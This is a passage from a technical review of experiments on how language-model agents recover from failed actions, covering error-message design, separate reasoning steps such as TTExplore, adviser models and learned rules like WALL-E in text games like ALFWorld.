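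That fits the results, but the message was also odd. In the example, it suggested a command from a Reddit tool after a call to a ticket system failed. A careful agent might well ask a person about such a message, and the benchmark counts asking as a failure. A command that matched the service would test more fairly whether the strongest models follow such suggestions too closely.

The added sentence seems to have caused the damage. When Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete the suggested step before the agents saw it, average recovery returned to 82%. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool gave 84%, so naming a usable tool added little to stating the cause alone. It made a large difference only when the cause didn't make the repair clear. On rate limits, "Wait before retrying." left recovery at 6%, while a message that named the call to repeat raised it to 88%.

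Error messages that suggested a wrong step did much less harm if the agent could take that step. With messages like "Call close_ticket first.", agents still recovered from expired credentials 81% of the time, probably because an agent can try the step and soon find out that it doesn't work, which it can't do with a command it has no way to run.

### More detail about an error in a program

Error messages can also vary in how much they reveal about the cause. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) studied this with 60 faulty programs in a little-used language called Shplait. Each program contained one type error, a mismatch between kinds of value, such as subtracting a number from a whole tree of data. Agents tried to repair each program ten times at each of four levels of detail in the error message.

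| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and where they clashed | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| All the code that led to the clash | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

(Because of a bug, the message with only the types sometimes included a location as well.)

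Qwen repaired more programs when the error message gave more detail. Its successful repairs usually came on the first edit, so the extra detail seems to have improved its first guess rather than helped it through a series of attempts. The location alone could mislead, because in 21 of the 60 programs the types clashed on a different line from the mistake, in one case 44 lines away. The longest message was more likely to include the true source.

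The pattern doesn't hold for every program. Qwen repaired one faulty search tree in all ten attempts when given the location, but only twice when given the full list of related code. Extra detail gives an agent more places to look, including wrong ones.

Haiku had little room to improve on the original programs, which implement standard algorithms. When Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced every name with two meaningless letters, its success fell sharply and the most detailed message helped more. Haiku did worse when given only the conflicting types than when given the test results, so its success no longer rose steadily with the detail of the message. Even without meaningful names, Haiku often recognised what a program was for. A model that knows the algorithm depends less on the error message, like an agent that already knows ALFWorld's rules.

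### Listing the actions that would work

An error message can list alternatives instead of explaining the failure. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this in 50 small TextWorld games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. If a command failed, the model received feedback and wrote a new plan, up to a total of four plans per game.

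| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the invalid command | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Its location and text, in labelled fields | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same details and up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same details and valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Pointing out the exact command that had failed helped little, and it made no clear difference whether the information came as a sentence or as structured data. When the feedback was only the error message, raising the limit from four plans to eight won no additional games for either model in a subset of 15 games.

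In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so `open chest` failed. The feedback listed `take spork from type 4 chest` among the valid commands, and the model used it in its next plan and won. The list also contained `close type 4 chest`, from which the model could have inferred that the chest was open, but it didn't need to infer this to win.

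A list of valid commands gives only limited help to an agent facing a hidden rule. It shows which commands will work now, but not why the last one failed. An agent holding the towel could use such a list to get through the game without inferring that its hand must be empty.

### How a record of failure can cause repetition

A failed call is also a piece of text in the model's context, and language models tend to reproduce text that they have just seen. *Feedback That Backfires*, the study in which very small models' probability of repeating a failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, measures this tendency. Let *a* be the failed call and *c* the context before the attempt. The "corrective gain" of the failure record is:

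G = log π(*a* | *c*) − log π(*a* | *c* + the failed call and its error message)

If G is positive, the record makes the agent less likely to repeat the call, which is the purpose of keeping the record. G was negative in all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For tool calls it averaged about −1 per token (a word or part of a word), so the record nearly tripled the odds of each token in the call. When the models always wrote the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, although they had never produced it before the failure.

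A model might repeat a failed call because it misunderstands the error or because it copies the call from earlier in the conversation. To separate these causes, the experiment replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase in the likelihood of a repeat. Rewriting the error message had little effect, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat slightly more likely.

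The study then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks, with different treatments of its failed calls.

| What stays in the context after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The failed call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 33% |
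| The failed call and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |
| Nothing | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure from the conversation led to by far the most repeated mistakes. It returned the model to the exact context where it had made the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will then repeat the mistake. With random sampling, the model might have chosen differently.

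Blocking repeated calls didn't raise the completion rate. In one run, the agent added fragments of the error message to its faulty call as an extra argument, so the call was no longer a repeat, but the agent was no closer to finding the cause. Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls did raise the completion rate, but there was no clear evidence that it reduced repetition, so it may have helped in some other way.

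These models are tiny by current standards. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) calculated the same gain for larger models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The gain was positive, about 0.5 per token, and the failure record increased the probability of a repeat in only about 12% of cases. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but copying probably can't explain most of the loops in stronger models.

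### Moving the message

In their main experiments, Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models on three kinds of failure. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, change it if the error named a wrong value, or stop and tell the user if the agent couldn't fix the problem. A short sentence of guidance stated which response was right. After a temporary failure, for example, it read "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

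An error normally comes back in a "tool message", the part of the conversation reserved for tool results. Woo and colleagues compared this with four alternatives.

| Form | Failed call and its result | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | At the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Deleted | In a note that restates the error, normally added to the user's earlier request |
| C3 | Kept | In the same note, as a new user message after the failure |
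| C4 | Deleted | In the same note, as a new user message |

The first study used C0, C1 and C2, with 60 scenarios for each kind of failure. The table gives the results for three of the study's models.

| Model | Repeats the call after a temporary failure (C0 / C1 / C2) | Stops after a failure it can't fix (C0 / C1 / C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 8% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
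| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% / 98% / 100% | 2% / 10% / 0% |

After a temporary failure, guidance in the tool message had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, but the model always followed the same guidance in a note. When the error named a value to change, though, guidance in the tool message raised the model's correct responses from 2% to 100%. Position had an effect even without guidance. When Woo and colleagues moved only the error into a note, Qwen3-8B went from never repeating the call after a temporary failure to always repeating it. But it also stopped in only 60% of the cases where it should have, down from 100%. Moving the error seems to have made the model more likely to call tools, whether or not that was the right response.

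Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and hardly ever stopped. It kept calling the tool in all 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call. This result led to the second study, which added C3 and C4. After failures that it couldn't fix, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases without any help (C0) and 100% with C3, but in only 2% when the failed call was deleted (C2).

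Across all the models, C3 beat C2 by about 4 to 5 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the two larger Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3. When Woo and colleagues inserted errors into records of real coding sessions, C3 led to the correct action in 56% to 58% of cases, 34 points more than C0.

Since the guidance states the correct response, these scores measure whether a model acts on advice, and not whether it can diagnose a failure.

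### ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

A program that adds guidance must first identify the kind of failure. Woo and colleagues built one that uses C3 and tested it on two public benchmarks. One of these, ToolMaze, inserts a temporary or permanent fault into a task that requires several tools.

| ToolMaze condition | 7–8B models, without guidance | 7–8B models, with guidance | 32–70B models, without guidance | 32–70B models, with guidance |
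|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary fault | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent fault | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Across the two kinds of fault, the pass rate rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. An agent passes on a temporary fault if it calls the failed tool again and succeeds, and on a permanent fault if it stops, even though the original task remains unfinished.

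The program gave correct guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's errors, wrong guidance for 4%, and none for 66%. An alternative with access to the exact kind of fault did 17 to 19 points better, although it put the guidance in the tool message, which was generally the weaker position. Accurate information about the failure can evidently make up for a weaker position.

Loud/Quiet has 24 longer tasks with faults such as timeouts, missing tools and silently corrupted data. The guidance made no measurable difference on these tasks. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Knowing the exact fault didn't help either. The benchmark scores the final state of the whole task, and Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change it.

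### Warnings that disrupt an agent

All of these messages follow an actual failure. A monitoring program can also warn an agent that it is likely to fail, but the warning may be wrong. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and tested two responses: adding a warning to the conversation, or undoing the agent's last action.

The predictions were good, but the warnings often hurt performance. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 37%. But on ALFWorld, they raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

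The difference depends largely on how often the agent would have failed anyway. Let *p* be its failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *p* was about 0.89, *r* about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 points. An intervention was far more likely to ruin a good run than to rescue a bad one, but there were very few good runs to ruin. With the same *r* and *d*, intervention would do harm if the agent failed less than about 82% of the time.

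More detailed warnings had mixed results. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved with no warning. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent had been about to succeed. An error message after a rejected action doesn't carry this risk, because the action has already failed.

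### How far a tool error resembles a hidden rule

The agent with the towel is much like one whose login has expired. Its command is well formed but fails because of a condition the command doesn't show. The repair is a familiar action in both cases, so stating the cause may be enough for the agent to recover. Given the message "I am already holding the cap", the robot's planner went straight to putting the cap down.

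Other tool errors are less similar to those in ALFWorld. An agent can find a wrong unit by rereading its own call, but rereading `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` doesn't help it see why the command failed. Repeating the call was the correct fix in the rate-limit scenarios, but in ALFWorld it only wastes steps.

The missing-permission scenarios come closest to testing an arbitrary rule, because nothing in ordinary experience suggests that logging in twice will restore access to one tool. No agent recovered in these scenarios without a suggested step, and many failed even with a suggestion.

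These experiments also measure whether an agent recovers from a particular failure, but a hidden rule applies for the rest of the game. An agent can follow the instruction "Put down the towel first" and complete the pickup, then try to take another object while its hand is full.

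## Experiments that add a separate reasoning step

Developers usually can't change an environment's error messages, but they can change what an agent does after reading one. Chen and colleagues did this with TTExplore, which they presented in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. It divides the agent's work between an actor, which plays the game, and a thinker, which reviews the run every six steps and tries to work out which hidden rule is causing trouble.

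### How TTExplore works

The actor is an ordinary ReAct agent. Its prompt contains the task, the available commands and some worked examples. The agent must write a thought of one or two lines before each action.

After every sixth action, the thinker receives the task, the commands and the full trajectory, then writes a much longer "deep thought". The thought typically contains a summary of progress, a guess at the hidden rule behind recent failures, and a revised plan. The program inserts it into the actor's context, where it stays for the rest of the run.

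Let *c* be the record when the thinker steps in, *d* the thought it writes, and *e* everything that has happened since. The thinker and the actor then follow two separate policies:

- The thinker writes *d* with probability π_thinker(*d* | *c*).
- The actor chooses its next action *a* with probability π_actor(*a* | *c*, *d*, *e*).

The thinker's prompt covers two situations. If all the replies so far make sense, the thinker should list the completed sub-goals and plan the next ones. If recent replies are confusing, it should look for a hidden rule that would explain them rather than assume the game is broken. When it is unsure, it should form hypotheses and plan ways to test them.

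Suppose the agent holding the towel has failed to pick up a cloth and a bar of soap. A good thought would be that its hand may have to be empty, with a plan to put the towel down and try the cloth again. The thinker can't run this test, so the actor has to follow the plan.

### Training a thinker by its results

The thinker can be any language model, including the one that plays the actor. Chen and colleagues also trained a specialist, Exp-Thinker, from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. It first learned to imitate 10,797 thoughts from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for each thought, but there is no simple way to grade a thought about a hidden rule. They graded it by what another model achieved after reading it:

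1. An agent already trained on the games completes a task. A program cuts its run into sub-tasks using the process score, the share of the task's intermediate goals reached so far.
2. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B attempts each sub-task. If it succeeds within five steps, the sub-task is too easy and the program discards it.
3. For the remaining sub-tasks, the program keeps the first five steps of that attempt, which probably contain some mistakes.
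4. The thinker reads this record and writes several alternative thoughts about it.
5. A frozen actor, whose own weights don't change, continues from each thought for up to ten steps. The thought earns a reward of 1 if the process score rises and 0 if it doesn't.

This produced 1,093 sub-tasks from ALFWorld and 5,139 from ScienceWorld. The training method, GRPO, compares each thought with the others written about the same record:

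advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four thoughts leads to progress, its advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and the other three get about −0.6 each. Training makes the successful thought more likely and the others less likely. If all four succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the thinker learns nothing, which is another reason to discard easy sub-tasks.

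Each training run contains only one thought. When a run contained several, they all received the same reward, so a useless thought could be rewarded because of a good one. With more than six thoughts per run, training consistently collapsed within about a hundred rounds. Runs averaging two or four thoughts worked less well than runs with one. Chen and colleagues also tried deducting 0.05 for each step before the agent first made progress, but this helped mainly on the two games used in training.

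### Results on five kinds of game

The tests used new tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, as well as three kinds of game that Exp-Thinker had not trained on. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions in a small grid of rooms. Jericho supplied 20 text adventures, and PDDL is a set of planning puzzles named after the language that defines them. Each run lasted at most 50 steps, so an actor received no more than eight thoughts. The table gives average process scores out of 100.

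| Game | LLaMA3-8B alone | LLaMA3-8B with Exp-Thinker | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Qwen2.5-7B with Exp-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 32.15 | 63.49 | 80.03 | 94.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 20.31 | 55.43 | 39.82 | 72.69 |
| BabyAI | 42.44 | 58.15 | 50.16 | 63.12 |
| Jericho | 14.23 | 26.31 | 8.95 | 19.94 |
| PDDL | 29.94 | 30.06 | 25.38 | 20.87 |
| Mean | 27.81 | 46.69 | 40.87 | 54.32 |

Without changing the actor or the game, the method raised the share of ALFWorld tasks completed from 7% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and from 69% to 90% for Qwen.

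The PDDL puzzles are the exception. Qwen solved 11 of the 60 without a thinker and 5 with Exp-Thinker. Every thinker that Chen and colleagues paired with Qwen lowered the number of puzzles solved, to between three and six, so training isn't the only cause of the drop. Two of the stronger thinkers still raised the process score, so with them the actor got further on average but finished fewer puzzles.

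An untrained thinker can also lower performance in ALFWorld. When Qwen2.5-7B served as its own thinker, its process score fell from 80.03 to 76.18, and it completed 77 of the 134 games instead of 92. In ScienceWorld, however, the same arrangement raised its score from 39.82 to 54.61.

### Separating the extra step from the training

TTExplore adds a pause for longer reasoning and, when Exp-Thinker is the thinker, a specially trained model. Exp-Thinker was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, so the published scores can be used to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the training. The table below averages these scores for the Qwen2.5-7B actor.

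| Thinker | ALFWorld and ScienceWorld | BabyAI, Jericho and PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as the actor | 65.4 | 32.1 |
| Exp-Thinker | 83.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, with its built-in reasoning | 72.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1 | 40.5 |

Adding the reasoning step raised scores by about 5 points on the two training games and 4 points on the other three. Training the thinker added another 18 points on the training games but less than 3 on the others. With LLaMA3-8B as the actor, replacing the untrained Qwen thinker with Exp-Thinker added 31 points on the training games and about 7 on the others, with most of the latter gain coming from BabyAI.

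So most of what Exp-Thinker learned seems specific to ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The new test tasks followed the same rules as the training tasks, so Exp-Thinker may have recalled ALFWorld's carrying limit from training instead of inferring it. The improvement in BabyAI suggests that Exp-Thinker also learned something more general, such as how to help an actor that is stuck.

For the Qwen actor, Exp-Thinker was the best thinker on both training games, but the untrained 72-billion-parameter model beat it on the other three. In an unfamiliar environment, a larger general model might therefore work better than a small specialist, although it costs more to run.

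A model that acts as its own thinker gains less. When Chen and colleagues tried this with four models, the models' mean process scores rose by 2.4 to 4.5 points. *ReFlect* (2026) suggests why the gains may be small. It prompted two models to check their work as they went and decide whether to change course. Across 60 problems each, Qwen changed its approach once, replacing one wrong answer with another, and Llama never did. Most of the reflections were boilerplate, such as "No contradictions with earlier steps." These models were answering standard reasoning problems as well as planning household tasks, but a thinker that finds nothing wrong would be equally unhelpful to an agent stuck with a towel.

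### Whether the thinker finds the right rule

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit reasoning about implicit rules. They did not check whether the rules in the thoughts were true, and the training reward doesn't depend on whether they are. For example, a thinker might write that the countertop is too crowded, so the agent should return the towel to its holder and then take the cloth. The rule is false, but the plan frees the agent's hand, so the pickup succeeds and the thought can get a reward of 1. A thought with the right rule but an unclear plan for the actor may get 0.

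The paper prints three thoughts, each from a different thinker, and only one concerns a puzzling failure. In a ScienceWorld task about animals, the agent was in the workshop and had repeatedly failed to `go to outside`. Exp-Thinker generated three possible explanations: the command might need different wording, the agent might have to open a door first, or it might have to name a route. The only door led to the hallway, so the plan was to go there and look around. This plan was sensible because it could help under more than one explanation, but Exp-Thinker had not inferred a specific rule.

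In the second example, Qwen2.5-72B was the thinker, advising an agent that had to put a clean plate on a countertop. The agent had already put the plate there without washing it. The thinker had the full record of the run and identified nothing confusing in the replies. It wrote a four-step plan: go to the sink, clean the plate, return to the countertop and put the plate down. The plan left out picking up the plate, which the game requires before the agent can clean it. If the actor followed the plan exactly, it would arrive at the sink empty-handed, and its attempt to clean the plate would fail with "Nothing happens."

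In the third, Qwen3-8B reviewed a search for two bars of soap. It found no failures to explain and recommended opening the next cabinet. Advice like this can improve a score by keeping a search orderly, without any inference about hidden rules.

The three examples show that a thinker can help in several ways, but they are too few to show how often each kind of thought occurs. Chen and colleagues could test how much the rule matters by deleting it from each thought and keeping the plan. They could also compare the rules with the game's code, or change ALFWorld's carrying rule and see whether Exp-Thinker detects the change.

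Their own direct evidence about behaviour comes from measures of variety. For LLaMA3-8B, they calculated:

- action diversity = number of different actions / number of actions taken
- action repetition = share of all actions that are among the run's three most frequent

With Exp-Thinker, diversity rose and repetition fell, and the same was true of the observations the agent received. This supports the claim that the thinker helps an actor escape from loops. It is weaker evidence that the actor has learned a rule, because these measures, like a count of repeated commands, miss an agent that breaks the same rule with one object after another. The invented six-step towel run ends in a successful pickup, but its diversity is only 4/6 and its repetition is 5/6, partly because the run is short.

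### The 97.76% result

Chen and colleagues achieved the paper's highest success rate, 97.76% on ALFWorld, with a Qwen2.5-7B actor that they had trained by reinforcement learning on 2,509 tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Exp-Thinker had also trained on these two games. Their comparison with methods that collect rules before the task, the best of which reached 84.33%, therefore needs similar care, as does their description of TTExplore as using no external knowledge.

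The trained actor alone completed 94.77% of the ALFWorld games, or 127, and adding Exp-Thinker raised the total to 131. In ScienceWorld, Exp-Thinker lowered the total from 70 of 90 tasks to 67. In BabyAI, it raised the process score from 50.62 to 60.25, a more impressive gain because neither the actor nor the thinker had trained on that game.

The 90.29% that an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B achieved with Exp-Thinker is a better measure of what the thinker adds in ALFWorld. Even in this case, the thinker had been exposed to the game's rules many times before the test.

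### An earlier warning about explanations

In 2024, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* questioned whether agents succeed because of the content of their thoughts. It tested several language models on ALFWorld with different versions of ReAct's worked examples. Some versions contained two failed actions and the reply "Nothing happens." Others also explained the failures, for instance with a thought that nothing happened because the agent didn't have the spray bottle.

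| Model | Standard examples | Failures shown | Failures shown and explained | Both examples from a different type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 43.3% | 41.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 47.0% | 44.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 53.3% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

All four models did worse when the examples explained the failures than when they only showed them. The differences are tiny for the two GPT-3.5 models, and the other two played only 60 games each, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. (The explanations concerned other games, so they were less relevant than a thought about the agent's own run.)

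In the last column, where neither example matched the task, success fell to single digits. This is the critique's main evidence that ReAct depended on examples resembling the task. ALFWorld's task types share the same rules and most of the same commands, so an agent that understood an example about cooling food should have been able to use it when washing a plate.

These models are now old, so the result is little evidence of what current ones can do. But the experiment's design would suit TTExplore. One condition replaced the useful thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task, and two of the four models did slightly or much better with it than with the standard examples. A similar test of TTExplore could give the actor a thought copied from another run. If the actor improved almost as much as with the original thought, the gain could not come from the rule that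 the thinker had inferred.

### When to stop and think

TTExplore's thinker interrupts the actor on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has gone wrong. If a pickup fails at step 7, the actor gets no help until step 12 and may repeat the same mistake in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues tried intervals of 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps with LLaMA3-8B as the actor. The best interval varied by game, but on average six steps worked best when LLaMA3-8B was its own thinker, and three worked best when the thinker was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers suggest that frequent advice helps when the advice is good, but that poor advice disrupts the actor. The fall in Qwen2.5-7B's ALFWorld score when it advised itself fits this explanation.

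An agent also needs to revise its plan as the game goes on. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) combines a planner that sets sub-goals with a short reflection before every action. For all three actors tested, it completed more ALFWorld tasks than the methods it was compared with. When the actor was the small Llama-3.1-8B, a competing method that planned but did not reflect every turn could do worse than acting without any thoughts. On Jericho, however, adding the planner to the reflections raised GPT-4o's success rate only from 35% to 40%, or one more game out of 20.

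The actor can also decide when to consult another model. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one, which reads the whole conversation and sends back advice. Anthropic suggests instructing the cheaper model to do this before it commits to an approach and whenever errors recur. But a weak model may not detect that it needs help. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had not consulted its adviser by the second turn, a reminder to do so raised its pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet models and slightly hurt the stronger Opus models.

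Asking too early also hurts performance. On tasks where agents normally made their first request at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that an adviser has little to work with if consulted before the agent has gathered any information. Likewise, a thinker can't infer much about a hidden rule from a run that contains only one failure.

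### The cost of trying again

Chen and colleagues compared TTExplore with two methods that allow up to five attempts at each task. Best-of-N keeps the best attempt. Reflexion, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, has an actor, an evaluator and a model that writes self-reflections. After a failed attempt, the actor tries again with the reflection in its context.

The actor was Qwen2.5-7B. These scores come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

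| Method | Mean process score | PDDL process score | Time compared with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.4 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| TTExplore with Exp-Thinker | 55.5 | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| Reflexion | 54.9 | 38.3 | 4.7 |
| Best-of-N | 66.3 | 54.0 | 5.0 |
| TTExplore and Best-of-N together | 70.2 | 43.8 | 7.5 |

TTExplore's clearest practical advantage is its speed. It matched Reflexion's mean score in less than a third of the time, not counting the time spent training Exp-Thinker.

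Best-of-N, which requires no reasoning about rules, scored almost 11 points higher than TTExplore. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, so with enough tries it can get past a hidden rule by luck. Combining the two methods gave the best mean score, but on the PDDL puzzles, adding the thinker lowered Best-of-N's score from 54.0 to 43.8.

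Best-of-N needs to start each attempt from a clean state, which isn't always possible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. It also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt was best. TTExplore suits such cases better because it works within a single run, and it may prevent further mistakes, though it can't undo earlier ones.

### Models that already reason before acting

The actors in Chen and colleagues' experiments were models such as LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, which don't reason at length unless prompted to. Current leading models reason at length by default, so a separate thinker might only repeat their work. But a reasoning model can settle on a wrong explanation, and a thinker that reads the whole run afresh might catch the mistake.

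A fair test would give a current reasoning model a game with unfamiliar rules and compare how well it plays with and without a copy of itself as the thinker, using the same total computation. The closest studies from 2026 use other tasks or change more than one thing at a time.

Some experiments show that instructions to reason can become redundant or harmful. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool for stopping to reason between actions. The tool, combined with a prompt that included examples of good reasoning, raised the model's success rate on airline customer-service tasks from 37% to 57%. Anthropic has since added a note recommending the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases.

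Martin (2026) describes a more direct conflict in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, where an old prompt told Claude Opus 5.5 to work through each customer-support ticket in a written scratchpad, although the model already reasons on its own. On three tickets, the model wrote the command it needed in its reasoning but never ran it. An agent that did this in ALFWorld would seem to know the rule but fail to act on it, and the format of its prompt would be the cause.

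*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about how competing firms choose their locations. A reasoning model got worse when the prompt made it repeat its own reasoning, but better when the prompt divided the work into separate stages. Dividing the work in the same way made GPT-4.1 mini, which has no built-in reasoning, worse on all eight questions. Extra structure may therefore help only if a model can reason well enough to use it.

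A separate adviser can still supply information the actor lacks. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise larger ones and, as in TTExplore, rewarded the advice based on its results. An untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on tax calculations from 64.8% to 52.0%, while a trained one raised it to 76.8%. The trained adviser also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 67.2% to 85.6%.

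Another adviser trained by Asawa and colleagues helped with translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written texts. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to GPT-5 already being close to a human expert's score of 51.6. Like Exp-Thinker, their advisers had practised on the same kind of task, so their success is evidence that learned knowledge can be passed on as advice, but not that an adviser can discover an unfamiliar rule from one run.

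*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 72 runs in which a strong model designed the supporting program for a weaker one. The program helped most when the weaker model made many correctable errors. As that model improved, the program had less to fix and was more likely to break what already worked. Chen and colleagues' results include small examples of this. Qwen2.5-72B's ALFWorld score fell from 93.84 to 92.91 when the model advised itself, and GPT-4o mini's ScienceWorld score fell from 86.23 to 83.87.

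Anthropic's tests of its adviser are more encouraging. In *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2.7 percentage points more coding problems with advice from Opus 4.6 than it did alone. Sonnet's built-in thinking was on only when it worked alone, so in this case the advice more than made up for the lost reasoning. But Opus is the stronger model, and the run with the adviser also used a different system prompt, so the result supports asking a better model for help more than adding another round of reasoning.

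*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the study closest to the problem of hidden rules, tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in games. Codex could already reorganise its observations and keep notes in files. One version of the program also arranged the observations by level and attempt, and required Codex to maintain a written account of how the game worked. This version did better, although Codex may not have received any additional facts about the game. The study suggests that Codex benefited from having to follow a useful procedure instead of devising its own, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure mattered.

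## Experiments with learned rules, memory and rollback

An agent that infers a hidden rule in one run usually loses it when the run ends. Even the advice from TTExplore's separate reasoning step stays in the actor's context only until the game ends. Researchers have tried to make rules last longer by extracting them from earlier runs, by exploring an environment before the first task arrives, and by rolling a failing run back to an earlier step while keeping notes on what went wrong.

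### Rules written as code

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, had a language model predict whether each action would succeed, then compared the predictions with what the game did. A wrong prediction shows where the game's rules differ from the model's expectations. Their method turns these differences into rules in five steps:

1. A program sorts the predictions into right and wrong ones.
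2. A language model reads the real trajectories and writes general rules about when an action will fail.
3. The model revises or discards rules that conflict with the trajectories.
4. The model translates each remaining rule into a short Python function.
5. A program runs these functions on the recorded actions, deletes any that make a wrong prediction, and keeps a small set that corrects as many of the model's mistakes as possible.

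WALL-E ended up with 11 rules for ALFWorld. One was that `take` fails if the agent is already holding an item. Before the agent sends a command, the program checks it against the rules, so the agent in the invented towel run would have had a different experience at step 3:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Command the agent proposes | `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` | `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` |
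| Check before sending | None | The item in hand is towel 1, so the rule predicts failure |
| What the agent reads | "Nothing happens." | "Action failed: Agent is already holding an item." |
| Game steps used | 1 | 0 |

The rule supplies the informative error message that ALFWorld lacks, and the agent can revise its command without using a step.

In the last of the five steps, the program chooses which rules to keep by maximising:

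Σⱼ *y*ⱼ − λ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the program keeps rule *i*, *y*ⱼ is 1 if at least one kept rule corrects wrong prediction *j*, and λ is a small penalty for each rule. Suppose the model wrongly predicted that five pickups would succeed, four with a full hand and one from the wrong place. A rule about full hands corrects four mistakes, and a rule about location corrects the fifth. A narrower rule, that `take` fails while the agent is holding a towel, might correct two of the first four. The program drops this rule because it corrects no additional mistakes.

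The program also drops rules that cover only outcomes the model already predicted correctly. It kept the full-hand rule, so the model, GPT-3.5, had presumably predicted that at least one pickup with a full hand would work.

WALL-E completed 95% of the 134 ALFWorld test games after six rounds of learning, compared with 74% for ReAct. An older planning method called RAFA also reached 95%. The carrying limit matters most in tasks that ask for two objects, and there WALL-E completed 100%, RAFA 82% and ReAct 51%. This fits the idea that the full-hand rule helped, but Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of removing rules only in Minecraft:

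| Minecraft agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules and no predictions | 37% |
| Predictions without rules | 38% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt, no predictions | 61% |
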